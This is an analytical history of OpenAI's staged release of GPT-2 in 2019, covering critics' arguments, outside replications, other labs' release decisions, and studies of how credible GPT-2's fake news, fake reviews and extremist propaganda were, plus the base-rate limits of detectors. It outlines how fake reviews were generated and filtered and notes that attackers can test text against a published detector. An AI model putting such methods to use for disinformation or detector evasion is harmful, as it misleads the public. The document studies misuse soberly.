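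Jokes like LeCun's bothered Lowe, though he did not name anyone. He thought that when famous researchers mock a laboratory for worrying about misuse, newcomers adopt the attitude without examining the argument.

In July, the Harvard scholar Yochai Benkler gave a more substantial reason for doubt. He argued that the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls, and works by triggering deep-seated hatred on subjects such as immigration. Mass-producing false text was therefore unlikely to affect most disinformation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019). If he was right, OpenAI was wrong to treat the supply of text as the main limit on propagandists.

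Zelikman was mostly worried about something else, and his main example was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. He wrote that in the American fight over net neutrality, people could spot fake public comments because they all followed nearly the same format, whereas a model like GPT-2 could write thousands of short comments that all differed. Such comments work through their number, so each one need not be inflammatory or even persuasive. Benkler's argument does not really address this case. But Zelikman had no evidence that anyone would use GPT-2 this way or that it would fool readers.

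Trying the technology changed some people's minds. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) called one of the "too dangerous" headlines overwrought. She then gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the false statement that vaccines cause autism. It produced a fluent and frightening paragraph with links to two real but irrelevant scientific papers, and she wrote that she began to understand OpenAI's hesitation. She had to run the program several times to get a coherent result, and even that contradicted itself. Her experience makes OpenAI's alarm more believable, because its staff had spent months looking at similar samples, but it is much weaker evidence that the samples would have done any damage.

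The critics also had a stake in how the public saw AI. Shevlane describes public perception as a shared resource that many researchers thought OpenAI was polluting. They feared that excitement would lead to disappointment and then to an "AI winter", a period in which funding disappears. One of them compared overstating progress to running up credit-card debt that the whole industry would have to repay. Shevlane writes that most researchers had informally agreed to play down the pace of progress in public, and OpenAI broke with this. Some of the anger was therefore about what OpenAI had done to the field's reputation, and researchers who believed OpenAI's concern was sincere could feel it as strongly as those who didn't.

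### The harm to open science

EFF's larger objection was that OpenAI had set a bad precedent. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Private laboratories have commercial reasons to keep their code and data secret, but the expectation of openness pushes them to share. If a respected laboratory could decide on its own to drop that expectation, others might follow, and EFF feared that research would come to resemble an arms race between corporations. This argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because other laboratories could abuse the precedent just as easily, and perhaps more easily, if OpenAI had been sincere.

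On the TWIML panel, Anandkumar added that withholding the model would mostly hurt students and academics with few resources. She thought it would do little to stop malicious users from reproducing GPT-2, because the published paper and blog post already gave them most of what they needed.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, made the most developed case for release in an open letter published there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thanked OpenAI for raising the question of misuse but disagreed with its answer. He argued that society has to restrict weapons and engineered viruses because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas knowing about a trick does. In his account, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop has done limited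 damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang concluded that the best defence against machine-written text was to make its power as widely known as possible.

He added that science depends on checking findings. Readers might trust OpenAI's results without seeing the model, but only because its earlier published work had earned it a reputation. Other laboratories, he said, would not always be honest.

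Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In the unicorn story, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. But when he first compared OpenAI's chosen samples with its unselected ones, he linked to the wrong page. Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, pointed this out, and Zhang acknowledged in a correction that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the chosen ones than he had thought.

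Zelikman wrote his defence as a reply to Zhang, whom he thanked for his comments on it. He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mostly use pictures to back up what they say in words, so a public that learned to distrust photographs could still rely on text. If it learned to distrust text, it would have three options, all of which he found unattractive: verifying everyone's identity, listening only to people it already trusted, or writing at such length that machines could not keep up.

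Zhang's argument has an odd consequence that neither of them drew. If public awareness is the best protection, then the alarming headlines helped protect people. Far more people read that a computer could write convincing fake news than would ever have downloaded the model's weights. The headlines probably exaggerated this ability, but someone deciding whether to trust an anonymous post may be safer with a little too much suspicion than too little.

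The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang could accept a short delay for an especially risky deceptive technology, and he urged OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract. EFF asked OpenAI to give at least academics full access. OpenAI could have adopted any of these proposals in February, and a fixed release date would have removed much of the suspicion that it simply wanted to stop publishing.

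Asked whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought withholding it gave everyone some time, but that an attacker with about $100,000 could build the model anyway, while defenders without that money would have neither the tool nor a real understanding of it. By the following week he had sided with OpenAI, telling Axios that it had done the right thing, "even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

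### Attention for the issue or for OpenAI

Lowe set out the theory that OpenAI was seeking hype more clearly than most of the people who believed it. According to the theory, OpenAI withheld the model because news outlets like stories about dangerous AI, and the coverage would make OpenAI better known and its safety work look more valuable. Lowe thought parts of this fitted the facts, since OpenAI plainly cared about recognition, had solicited the coverage, and, as a non-profit, could expect fame to bring in donations. He admitted that nobody could know whether influence and money were its main motive. He believed OpenAI because he knew many of the people there, which is a reasonable basis for his own trust but doesn't give people who don't know them a reason to share it.

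The publicity theory conflates a wish for debate with a wish for fame. Clark's lawn-mower comparison is good evidence that OpenAI wanted debate, and Brundage described the aim in the same way. Zelikman defended that aim under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought GPT-2 was a useful practice case because the stakes were fairly low. He also thought that flatly refusing to release the model would move people more than promising to release it once the laws had improved.

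The wish to warn about AI's risks and the wish for publicity are difficult to separate in practice. OpenAI presented itself as the lab that took those risks seriously, so a news story about them that began with GPT-2 also promoted OpenAI. A senior employee told Shevlane about reading a Google post in January 2019 that listed realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar model. The employee recalled thinking that others were about to start talking about this, and that "we should try and frame this". Framing the discussion is a policy aim, but a competitor would also want to do it.

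The embargo is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was sincere. Suppose a sincerely worried laboratory that wanted a public debate would brief reporters in advance 80% of the time, and an insincere one 90% of the time. A reader who started at even odds would then lower the probability of sincerity only to 47%. Letting journalists try the model before researchers is somewhat stronger evidence. If a sincere laboratory would do that 40% of the time and an insincere one 60%, the same reader would go from even odds to 40%. These figures are guesses, and the two results should not be combined as if they were independent, because both facts come from one press plan. Both shifts are also small enough for other evidence to outweigh.

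OpenAI's behaviour after the headlines appeared is weak evidence against the charge of hype-seeking. OpenAI told the press that it had not meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous. Clark spent the following days answering critics on Twitter, where he asked how anyone should assess risks that can only be discovered by testing. Askell and Brundage joined a live panel with people who had attacked them. A laboratory that wanted only fame could have kept quiet, although by then OpenAI also had a reputation to repair.

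Commentators disagreed about Clark's hypothesis that leading with the leak would produce a better discussion. The Next Web wrote that it had failed, because the AI community spent its energy on the hyperbole in the press instead of on publication ethics. In Lawfare, Crootof credited OpenAI with fostering a public debate by stating what it was withholding and why. In August Peter Eckersley, the research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of his organisation.

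## Whether others could build the same model

OpenAI published its method but not the weights of its larger models, which created an unplanned test of whether withholding them mattered. If outsiders could quickly train and publish an equivalent model, withholding GPT-2 achieved little. Outsiders took about six months to publish one. Several groups built something similar sooner but chose not to publish it, and their restraint is much harder to interpret.

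### A student's copy that fell short

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first outsider to threaten to publish a copy. Leahy (2019) announced on 6 June that he had replicated the full model. He planned to release it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind.

Leahy told Shevlane that he had never built a model of this type before, that he had spent about 200 hours on this one, and that OpenAI's published code gave him roughly 80% of what he needed. Google supplied the computing power, worth about $43,000, for free through a programme for researchers. Leahy had almost given up because his first allocation was too small, but then Google's staff asked him for feedback, heard what he was attempting and offered him a far larger machine.

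OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to slow down people who wanted to copy it, but its warnings helped motivate at least one of them. Leahy thought the warnings had turned the model into a myth, which made copying it "much cooler".

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of the GPT-2 paper's authors. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to publish.

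Buck Shlegeris then changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, told Leahy that he did not expect GPT-2 itself to do much harm. But he argued that researchers would eventually build something dangerous, and that by then they would need a habit of giving one another time. Leahy agreed at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm, and announced his reversal on 13 June. OpenAI had also given setting a precedent as a reason for withholding the model, and that reason persuaded Leahy after its concern about misuse had not.

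Leahy's model also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* published the same day, he gave corrected scores, which OpenAI had helped him calculate. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test | Full GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

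On LAMBADA, Leahy's model did worse than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had beaten. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. His first evaluation had misled him because he had let test material leak into the training data and used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. A later profile, Improve the News Foundation's *Connor Leahy*, overstates his result by saying he "reverse-engineered" GPT-2.

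Since the model was weak, he gave up little by withholding it. But he stopped work even though he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. He also thought others could use his weights as a shortcut to a better model.

Leahy's failure counts against the critics' claim that GPT-2 was easy to copy. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but small differences in training still ruined the result. Rowan Zellers, who had just built a similar model, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data. Zellers thought another month and more money might have been enough.

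### Two master's students publish a working copy

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of the full GPT-2's size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues presented the model as the work of two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling.

They started from the training code for Grover, the model that Zellers's team had built, and changed it to match GPT-2's task. They left most of Grover's settings alone. For training text they rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased WebText:

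- They collected web links that had earned more than three upvotes on Reddit.
- They removed Wikipedia pages and anything not in English.
- They deleted near-duplicates by comparing overlapping runs of five words or word fragments.
- They dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be incoherent.

OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its data, so the Brown students had to guess at some of the steps. They emailed the GPT-2 researchers several times and got no answer. OpenAI had talked Leahy through his decision within a day, but the students never contacted its policy team, and the researchers apparently did not pass their emails on. The students published their dataset along with the weights, though OpenAI has never released the original dataset.

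Gokaslan and colleagues reported that OpenGPT-2's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane describes its scores as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version. That makes OpenGPT-2 the first comparable model that anyone could download.

The students put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided free. They had used about $500,000 worth in all to train ten models with different methods, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. That estimate assumes a single successful run, but the students couldn't know their first model was the best until they had trained the other nine.

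They justified publication by arguing that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, when many others could copy it as they had. They also argued that models of this kind were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records OpenGPT-2 as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have copied the model. That is fair, but the students met those requirements with Google's funding and Grover's code, and a spammer working in February would have had neither.

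### What other developers kept back

At least five other developers announced models of this kind in 2019, and each made its own decision about what to publish.

| Model and developer | Announced | Made public | Kept back at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion parameters (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | May | Training code, smaller models, detectors of all sizes | Largest text generator, until September |
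| Conversational model (Hugging Face) | May | Code and a trained chatbot | A larger model |
| HAIM (AI21 Labs) | August | A version with 345 million parameters | Anything larger |
| Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters (NVIDIA) | August | Training code | Weights |
| CTRL, 1.63 billion parameters (Salesforce) | September | Code and full weights | No part of the model |

Zellers's team built Grover to write fake news articles so that it could study how to detect them. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, gave it the same design as GPT-2 and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. They used 256 processor cores for two weeks at $0.30 per core-hour:

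$$256\times 336\ \text{hours}\times \$0.30\approx \$25{,}800$$

Collecting the data cost another $10,000. Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that his team had shared the largest version with more than 30 research groups. He vetted applicants partly by searching for their names online, which would not have stopped a careful impostor. He considered the model fairly harmless and told Shevlane that he kept it from the public because releasing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way".

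Like OpenAI, Grover's team restricted access to its model's weights, but unlike OpenAI it released its training code, and OpenGPT-2 was built on that code. NVIDIA also restricted access to weights but published software for splitting the training of a huge model across many of its chips. Gokaslan said that with this software and enough money, a high-school student could train such a model.

Hugging Face wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from heavily, and that the company expected OpenAI to release its own model soon anyway. In the meantime, Hugging Face's *How to build a State-of-the-Art Conversational AI with Transfer Learning* gave readers a finished chatbot based on OpenAI's smaller models, with code for retraining it for less than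 $20.

AI21 Labs was an Israeli start-up with 20 employees and $9.5 million in funding, according to Synced (2019). Its HAIM system took the beginning and end of a text and wrote the middle. The company thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still followed OpenAI's lead, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

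Salesforce released its own large language model in 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that users could steer with control codes, labels placed before the text to set its style or subject. One code produced text in the manner of a Reddit conspiracy-theory forum. In its announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, Salesforce called CTRL the largest language model yet released to the public. Before the release, Salesforce consulted experts at the Partnership on AI and outside members of its own ethics council.

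Shevlane treats Salesforce's release of CTRL as a defection from OpenAI's staged release, but Solaiman and colleagues listed it as an early trial of the review processes that OpenAI was developing with the Partnership on AI. Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI was promoting two norms: delaying risky models and thinking carefully before publishing them. Salesforce followed only the second. Because a company can follow that norm whether or not it publishes, the number of companies that follow it is weak evidence of how much it restrains anyone.

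### How much time the withholding bought

OpenGPT-2 came out on 22 August, 189 days (just over six months) after OpenAI's announcement on 14 February. Shevlane puts the delay at about 4 to 7 months. OpenAI withheld its own full model for another 75 days, during which anyone could download a comparable one.

The delay was shorter for anyone with skill and money. Zellers's team started in April and had a model as large as GPT-2 by late May. In February, an assistant professor at New York University had predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two, which was about right for an expert team. A well-funded government or criminal group could probably have had its own copy by the spring, so the full six-month delay mainly applied to people who could not build the model themselves.

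OpenAI said in August that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2. None of them had released a full-size model by then, so the public waited longer for one than the difficulty of building it required. But OpenAI did not name the groups or report how good their models were, and Leahy's case shows how loosely people could use the word "replicated". OpenAI also said that conversations with such groups were hard to arrange, because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and nobody knew whom to approach.

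The estimate of six months also depends on what withholding is compared with. It delayed public access by that long if the alternative was releasing everything in February. But if the alternative was saying nothing about GPT-2, OpenAI may have made the first public copy appear sooner, because it told the world that the method worked, published code and a recipe, and made the model famous. Other laboratories were close behind, though, so the silence might not have lasted long.

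### What a copy costs now

For a while, the cost of training limited who could reproduce GPT-2. Most 2019 estimates for a single full-size training run were between $25,000 and $50,000, at most half the $100,000 that Jeremy Howard had guessed an attacker would need. A hobbyist could not easily afford such a run, but a company could.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the price of training a "GPT-2 class" model from scratch at around $20. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, introduced nanochat, a project for training a small chatbot, as "The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy", a title listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-2’ directory*. These prices are not strictly comparable with those from 2019, because a model can be in GPT-2's class without having 1.5 billion parameters, and a chatbot needs extra training. Still, the price fell from $50,000 to $20, a factor of 2,500, and the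 drop would be steep even after a large correction.

So OpenAI could not have kept a model like GPT-2 scarce for long, whatever it did with its own copy. A delay of months could still be worthwhile, but only if people used it for something specific, such as building detectors.

### Futile, or the start of a norm?

Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful because others could replicate GPT-2 so easily. This argument is strongest for the 75 days after OpenGPT-2 appeared. It is weaker for the spring and early summer, when nobody had put a comparable model online and the people who could have done so were mostly researchers with little interest in spam.

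Huyen also thought the episode might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a careful release but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare". His own institute had followed OpenAI's example with Grover, so he was more sceptical of the publicity than of the caution.

Those who see a norm spreading can point to how many groups held back when nobody could force them to. They include Leahy, Zellers's team, Hugging Face, AI21 and NVIDIA, along with researchers at Facebook and Harvard who trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detection and did not release it. Only the Brown students and Salesforce published full-size models before anyone else in this group did. That is six out of eight, which looks like a success until one asks what a voluntary delay requires. If each of $n$ groups independently holds back with probability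 $q$, the chance that all of them do is

$$P(\text{no public copy})=q^n$$

If eight groups each had an independent 75% chance of withholding the model, the chance that all eight would withhold it is only 10%. Even if each group's chance were 95%, it would be 66%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member most inclined to act decides for everyone. Real groups also watch one another, which can make release more likely. Zellers's team released its largest model in September, explaining that similar models were already public.

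Shevlane found that Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers's team and Salesforce had all trained their models on Google's cloud. Google could have delayed at least the two student projects by refusing to sponsor them, which would have been a more effective control than trying to persuade researchers. But Gokaslan believed Google was giving away computing time partly because it competed with NVIDIA and wanted papers that showed off its own chips. Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about the company handing out dangerous computing power.

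Commercial motives also make the restraint hard to interpret. NVIDIA sells chips, so publishing training code helps its business much more than giving away a finished model does. One OpenAI employee made this point to Shevlane, and another said that NVIDIA had kept the weights private to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the decision is little evidence for one over the other. AI21 was developing writing technology and may not have wanted to give its best model to competitors. Hugging Face expected a short wait, so it had little to lose by waiting.

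Zellers's case is the best evidence that the norm had some influence of its own. As an academic, he had every incentive to publish, and unlike OpenAI, he thought that keeping such models from researchers was riskier than releasing them. He still kept his largest model off the public internet for about four months because some of his colleagues would have objected.

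## Experiments on how far GPT-2 could deceive

Withholding GPT-2 kept a comparable model off the public internet for about six months. The value of that delay depends partly on how well GPT-2 could deceive people. When OpenAI announced its decision in February 2019, it reported no tests of this on readers. Researchers ran such tests that summer and autumn. OpenAI could not have based its decision on their results, but the results can show whether its fear was plausible.

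### The best three texts out of twenty

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain ran the best-known tests. They imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes a believable continuation. For their first test, they gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had it continue the story 20 times, and picked the three continuations that seemed most convincing. About 500 people then read the two original paragraphs, followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the article.

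Kreps and McCain reported the results that summer in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Of the people who read the real article, 83% called it credible, compared with 72% for the most successful GPT-2 text and 58% for the least successful.

*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported the full series of experiments the following year, with an added co-author from OpenAI. According to its appendix, 125 people read each version in the first test. With groups of that size, a rough calculation puts the true gap behind the observed scores of 83% and 72% anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. One reader in six did not find the real New York Times story credible, so the question evidently captured a loose impression more than a considered judgement.

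The winning texts were not very good. In one, a congressman chairs a committee that does not exist. In another, the initials of Kim Jong Un's father are "DPRK", which is actually the abbreviation of North Korea's official name. Kreps and colleagues list both as examples of the obvious errors they screened out, yet both appear in the texts they printed as the ones people read. At least 58% of readers still found each text credible.

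Kreps and McCain later wrote, in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that readers can notice factual and grammatical errors in machine-written text and still believe it is authentic. The two genuine paragraphs at the top probably helped, since readers who had just accepted them had little reason to become suspicious at the third. The survey did not test how readers would respond to a false opening, which a real campaign would have to use.

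This first test used the medium model, which had been public since May. Kreps and McCain chose it because a real propagandist would have had to use it too. The test therefore gave OpenAI no direct information about the models it was still withholding.

Kreps and colleagues then repeated the survey with the two largest models. To make the task harder, they gave GPT-2 only one sentence of the real article in half the cases. About 100 people read each version. They wrote that readers found the medium model's text much less credible than the Times article, but rated text from the larger two as equally credible, and in one case more credible. Although a person had again chosen the best outputs, the results supported OpenAI's belief that the larger models were more deceptive than those it had released by May.

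### Removing the human editor

Picking the best outputs by hand shows what a patient propagandist could achieve. But OpenAI had worried about scale, and having to read 20 stories to find three usable ones limits how many a person can produce. Kreps and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on 16 and 17 October to measure what GPT-2 could do without anyone selecting its outputs.

The researchers worked with OpenAI to generate 300 stories from each of the three larger models. A short program then deleted stray advertising lines, invitations to subscribe and any unfinished last sentence, but it kept every story, however bad. The researchers drew 200 stories per model at random and showed each participant a different one, with about 200 participants per model. They asked how credible, believable and accurate the story was and how clearly it explained the event.

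OpenAI published the resulting credibility scores, out of 10, when it released the full model in November.

| Model | Credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (355M) | 6.07 | – | May |
| Large (774M) | 6.72 | 0.65 | August |
| Full (1.5B) | 6.91 | 0.19 | November |

These scores are not comparable with the 72% and 83% from the first survey, which are the shares of readers who accepted one selected text. The scores are averages over many unselected texts, and a score of 6.91 does not mean that 69% of readers believed the story. The October participants read only machine-written stories, so their scores do not show how close GPT-2 came to a human journalist.

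They are better suited to comparing the models with one another. Kreps and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of ratings instead of just the averages. The medium model's ratings differed clearly from those of both larger models. The test gave a p-value of 0.956 for the large and full models. If their stories were equally credible, chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 96% of the time. With only 200 readers per model, the test could have missed a small advantage for the full model, but probably not a large one.

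The large model, which OpenAI had released two months before the survey, accounted for more than three quarters of the measured gain from the medium model to the full model. By this measure, OpenAI withheld much more deceptive ability between May and August than between August and November.

### Fake reviews from the smallest model

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker with little skill could produce fake product reviews with the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day. Unlike a fake news story, which has to convince its reader of something, a fake review only has to pass as one more opinion among hundreds.

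Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, which took two weeks, and separately on 560,000 Yelp reviews, which took five days. OpenAI had withheld its training code, but they found a working substitute on GitHub, a code-sharing site. To make a fake, they gave the model a real review and had it generate a similar one. The fake kept the original's opinion, favourable or unfavourable, only about two thirds of the time, so they used a second program, based on Google's BERT, to discard fakes with the wrong opinion. This program classified opinions correctly about 96% of the time.

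Eighty volunteers then looked at sets of four short reviews, one real and three fake, and tried to pick the real one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Against the fine-tuned GPT-2, the volunteers succeeded 26% of the time with Amazon reviews and 28% with Yelp reviews. They rated the fake Amazon reviews as slightly more fluent than the real ones, but found the real Yelp reviews more fluent than the fakes.

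The researchers cut every review to its first three sentences, which made the test easier for GPT-2 by giving it little room to contradict itself. Volunteers did no better on Amazon reviews when the fakes came from an older type of language model, though they spotted the real Yelp review 35% of the time. The older type of model could therefore already write passable fake reviews. Adelani and colleagues were more concerned that their method required less skill. Earlier methods had needed an expert to build a tailored system and correct its output, while theirs combined parts that anyone could download.

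The result supports OpenAI's general fear that language models would make deception easier. But withholding the three larger models in February could not have prevented this kind of misuse, because an attacker who wanted short, ordinary text already had a good enough tool.

### Imitating extremists

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI reported that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. The same model could therefore serve very different movements, and whoever fine-tuned it did not need to write the propaganda themselves.

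From this work, the Middlebury researchers Blazakis, McGuffie and Newhouse predicted in *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* that sophisticated language models would become one of the main tools in extremists' information arsenals. But text that resembles propaganda may not recruit anyone, and extremist movements have rarely been short of people willing to write it. In 2026, with far stronger models in wide use, an assessment in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, concluded that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but found limited evidence that they fundamentally alter terrorism.

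### Why a 95% accurate detector is mostly wrong

Software might recognise GPT-2's text even if readers could not. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but its usefulness depends on how much of the text it examines is machine-written.

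Suppose a website checks 10,000 posts, 1% of which are synthetic, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both synthetic and human posts. It will flag 95 of the 100 synthetic posts, but it will also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 human posts, or 495. About 84% of the 590 flagged posts will therefore have been written by people.

In general, if a share $b$ of texts is synthetic and the detector has accuracy $a$ on both kinds, the probability that a flagged text is synthetic is

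$$P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{a\,b}{a\,b+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

With 99.9% accuracy, the minimum OpenAI had named in August, the detector would flag almost all of the 100 synthetic posts and only about 10 human ones. The share of flagged posts that were synthetic would rise from 16% to 91%. If there were only 10 synthetic posts instead of 100, though, about half of the flagged posts would be human.

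| Share of texts that are synthetic | Flags correct at 76.5% accuracy | At 95% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 27% | 68% | 99% |

The 76.5% column comes from Adelani and colleagues' test of OpenAI's detector on their fake reviews. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real texts it wrongly flags. The rate was 23.5% for OpenAI's detector and about 39% and 41% for two rival tools. Random guessing would give 50%. Combining all three tools barely helped.

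The drop from 95% is unsurprising, because OpenAI had trained its detector on general web text and the full model's output, whereas the reviews were short and came from a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned. OpenAI had warned in August that fine-tuning made detection harder. It also found that accuracy depended heavily on the method used to sample words from the model. An attacker controls both, and can use a published detector to check whether a text will escape detection. When OpenAI released the detector to help researchers, it acknowledged this last problem.

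A weak detector can still be useful for investigating an account instead of a single text. At 95% accuracy, a flag is 19 times as likely on a synthetic text as on a human one. If 1% of accounts post only synthetic text and the rest post none, one flagged post means a 16% chance that the account is synthetic, as calculated above. Three flagged posts out of three would raise that to about 99% if the detector's errors were independent. They often aren't, since a person with a stilted style may set off the detector every time. But this reasoning helps explain Middlebury's finding that detectors had low accuracy on the synthetic propaganda, yet could give experts reasonable suspicion that someone was generating it.

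OpenAI could also argue that releasing the full model would help people detect generated text. OpenAI's researchers found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, but that training detectors on such text made them more accurate and robust. Outsiders who wanted to build a good detector therefore needed output from a large model, and preferably the freedom to vary how the model generated it. Supervised access could have met some of this need.

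### Convincing readers without changing their minds

All these studies measured whether people or programs could recognise machine-written text. To do harm, disinformation also has to reach people and affect what they think or do. Kreps and colleagues tested part of this in September 2019, when they showed 1,506 people stories about migrants heading for the American border.

The researchers took one story each from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. Participants read either an original story, a version that the full GPT-2 had written from the original's first sentence, or the GPT-2 version with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content. Two people had ranked 20 outputs for quality, and the researchers used the best to represent what a capable propagandist would choose.

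None of the stories changed participants' views on immigration. Support for a border wall followed party lines whatever people had read. The warning made both Republicans and Democrats more doubtful of the fake Huffington Post article, although that article suited Democrats' politics. It didn't change Democrats' view of the fake Fox article, because they already believed so little of it.

This is some evidence against the fear that GPT-2 could manipulate public opinion, and it fits Yochai Benkler's argument that a shortage of text had not held propagandists back. But most Americans had already made up their minds about immigration, and one short story is little exposure. Kreps and McCain also pointed out in Brookings that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried in 2016 to entrench people's attitudes, not to change them. A propagandist might also produce so much noise that citizens stop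 listening to any news. A survey in which each person reads one article cannot detect either effect.

In the first Cornell survey, roughly a quarter of those who read the real Times article said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion of those who read the least credible GPT-2 text said the same. Perhaps people share stories without much regard for whether they are true, in which case better writing would add little to a campaign's reach. But with 125 readers in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

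The participants were also younger than the average American, and more than half had a college degree, compared with about a third in a national survey. In the immigration experiment, graduates were generally harder to fool, so the general public might have found GPT-2 somewhat more credible than these participants did. None of the experiments measured how much money GPT-2 would save a propagandist, which was central to OpenAI's original concern.

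### Cautious in August, inclined to release in November

OpenAI used the Cornell results in both of its later release decisions. In August, it became "more cautious" because of the 72% and 83% figures and evidence that the news-writing model Grover could produce more plausible propaganda than people did. It released the large GPT-2 the same day.

OpenAI chose the most alarming of the three Cornell figures and did not mention the 58%. It did disclose that the 72% came from a single group of readers and that a person had selected the samples. Oddly, it published an alarming result and then acted as it presumably would have after a reassuring one. A charitable explanation is that the result concerned a model that was already public, so it supported caution about the technology in general but did not show that the next model was much worse. OpenAI also withheld the full model for a few more months,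 but it did not say that it would have released that model sooner if readers had been harder to fool.

In August, OpenAI most needed a comparison of the large model with the medium one. The appendix gives two dates for the first survey of the large model, 10 August and 9 September, so Kreps and McCain may not have run it until after the release. They did the automated comparison in October, and it showed a gain of 0.65 points from the medium model to the large one, more than three times the gain from the large model to the full one.

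Because that last gain was small, OpenAI was "more inclined" to release the full model in November. The reasoning holds up well, since OpenAI could not recall the large model and anyone could already download OpenGPT-2, the Brown students' copy. But a model that readers find no more credible might still be risky because it is easier to fine-tune or steer.

It is harder to say whether the survey changed OpenAI's mind. If a small gain made OpenAI more inclined to release the model, a large gain should have made it less inclined, but the gain was small, so nobody could observe that. A laboratory that followed the evidence would have released the full model after this result, and so would one that had settled on a date in the summer and wanted supporting figures, so the release is little evidence of which kind OpenAI was.

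Two details support the second explanation. OpenAI explained how the credibility scores affected its willingness to release the model, but did not do the same for Middlebury's finding, which pointed the other way. The survey also finished only 19 days before a release that OpenAI had been planning since August. OpenAI still had time to postpone, and a startling result might have led it to do so, but the experiments more likely served as a final check on a plan it already expected to carry out.

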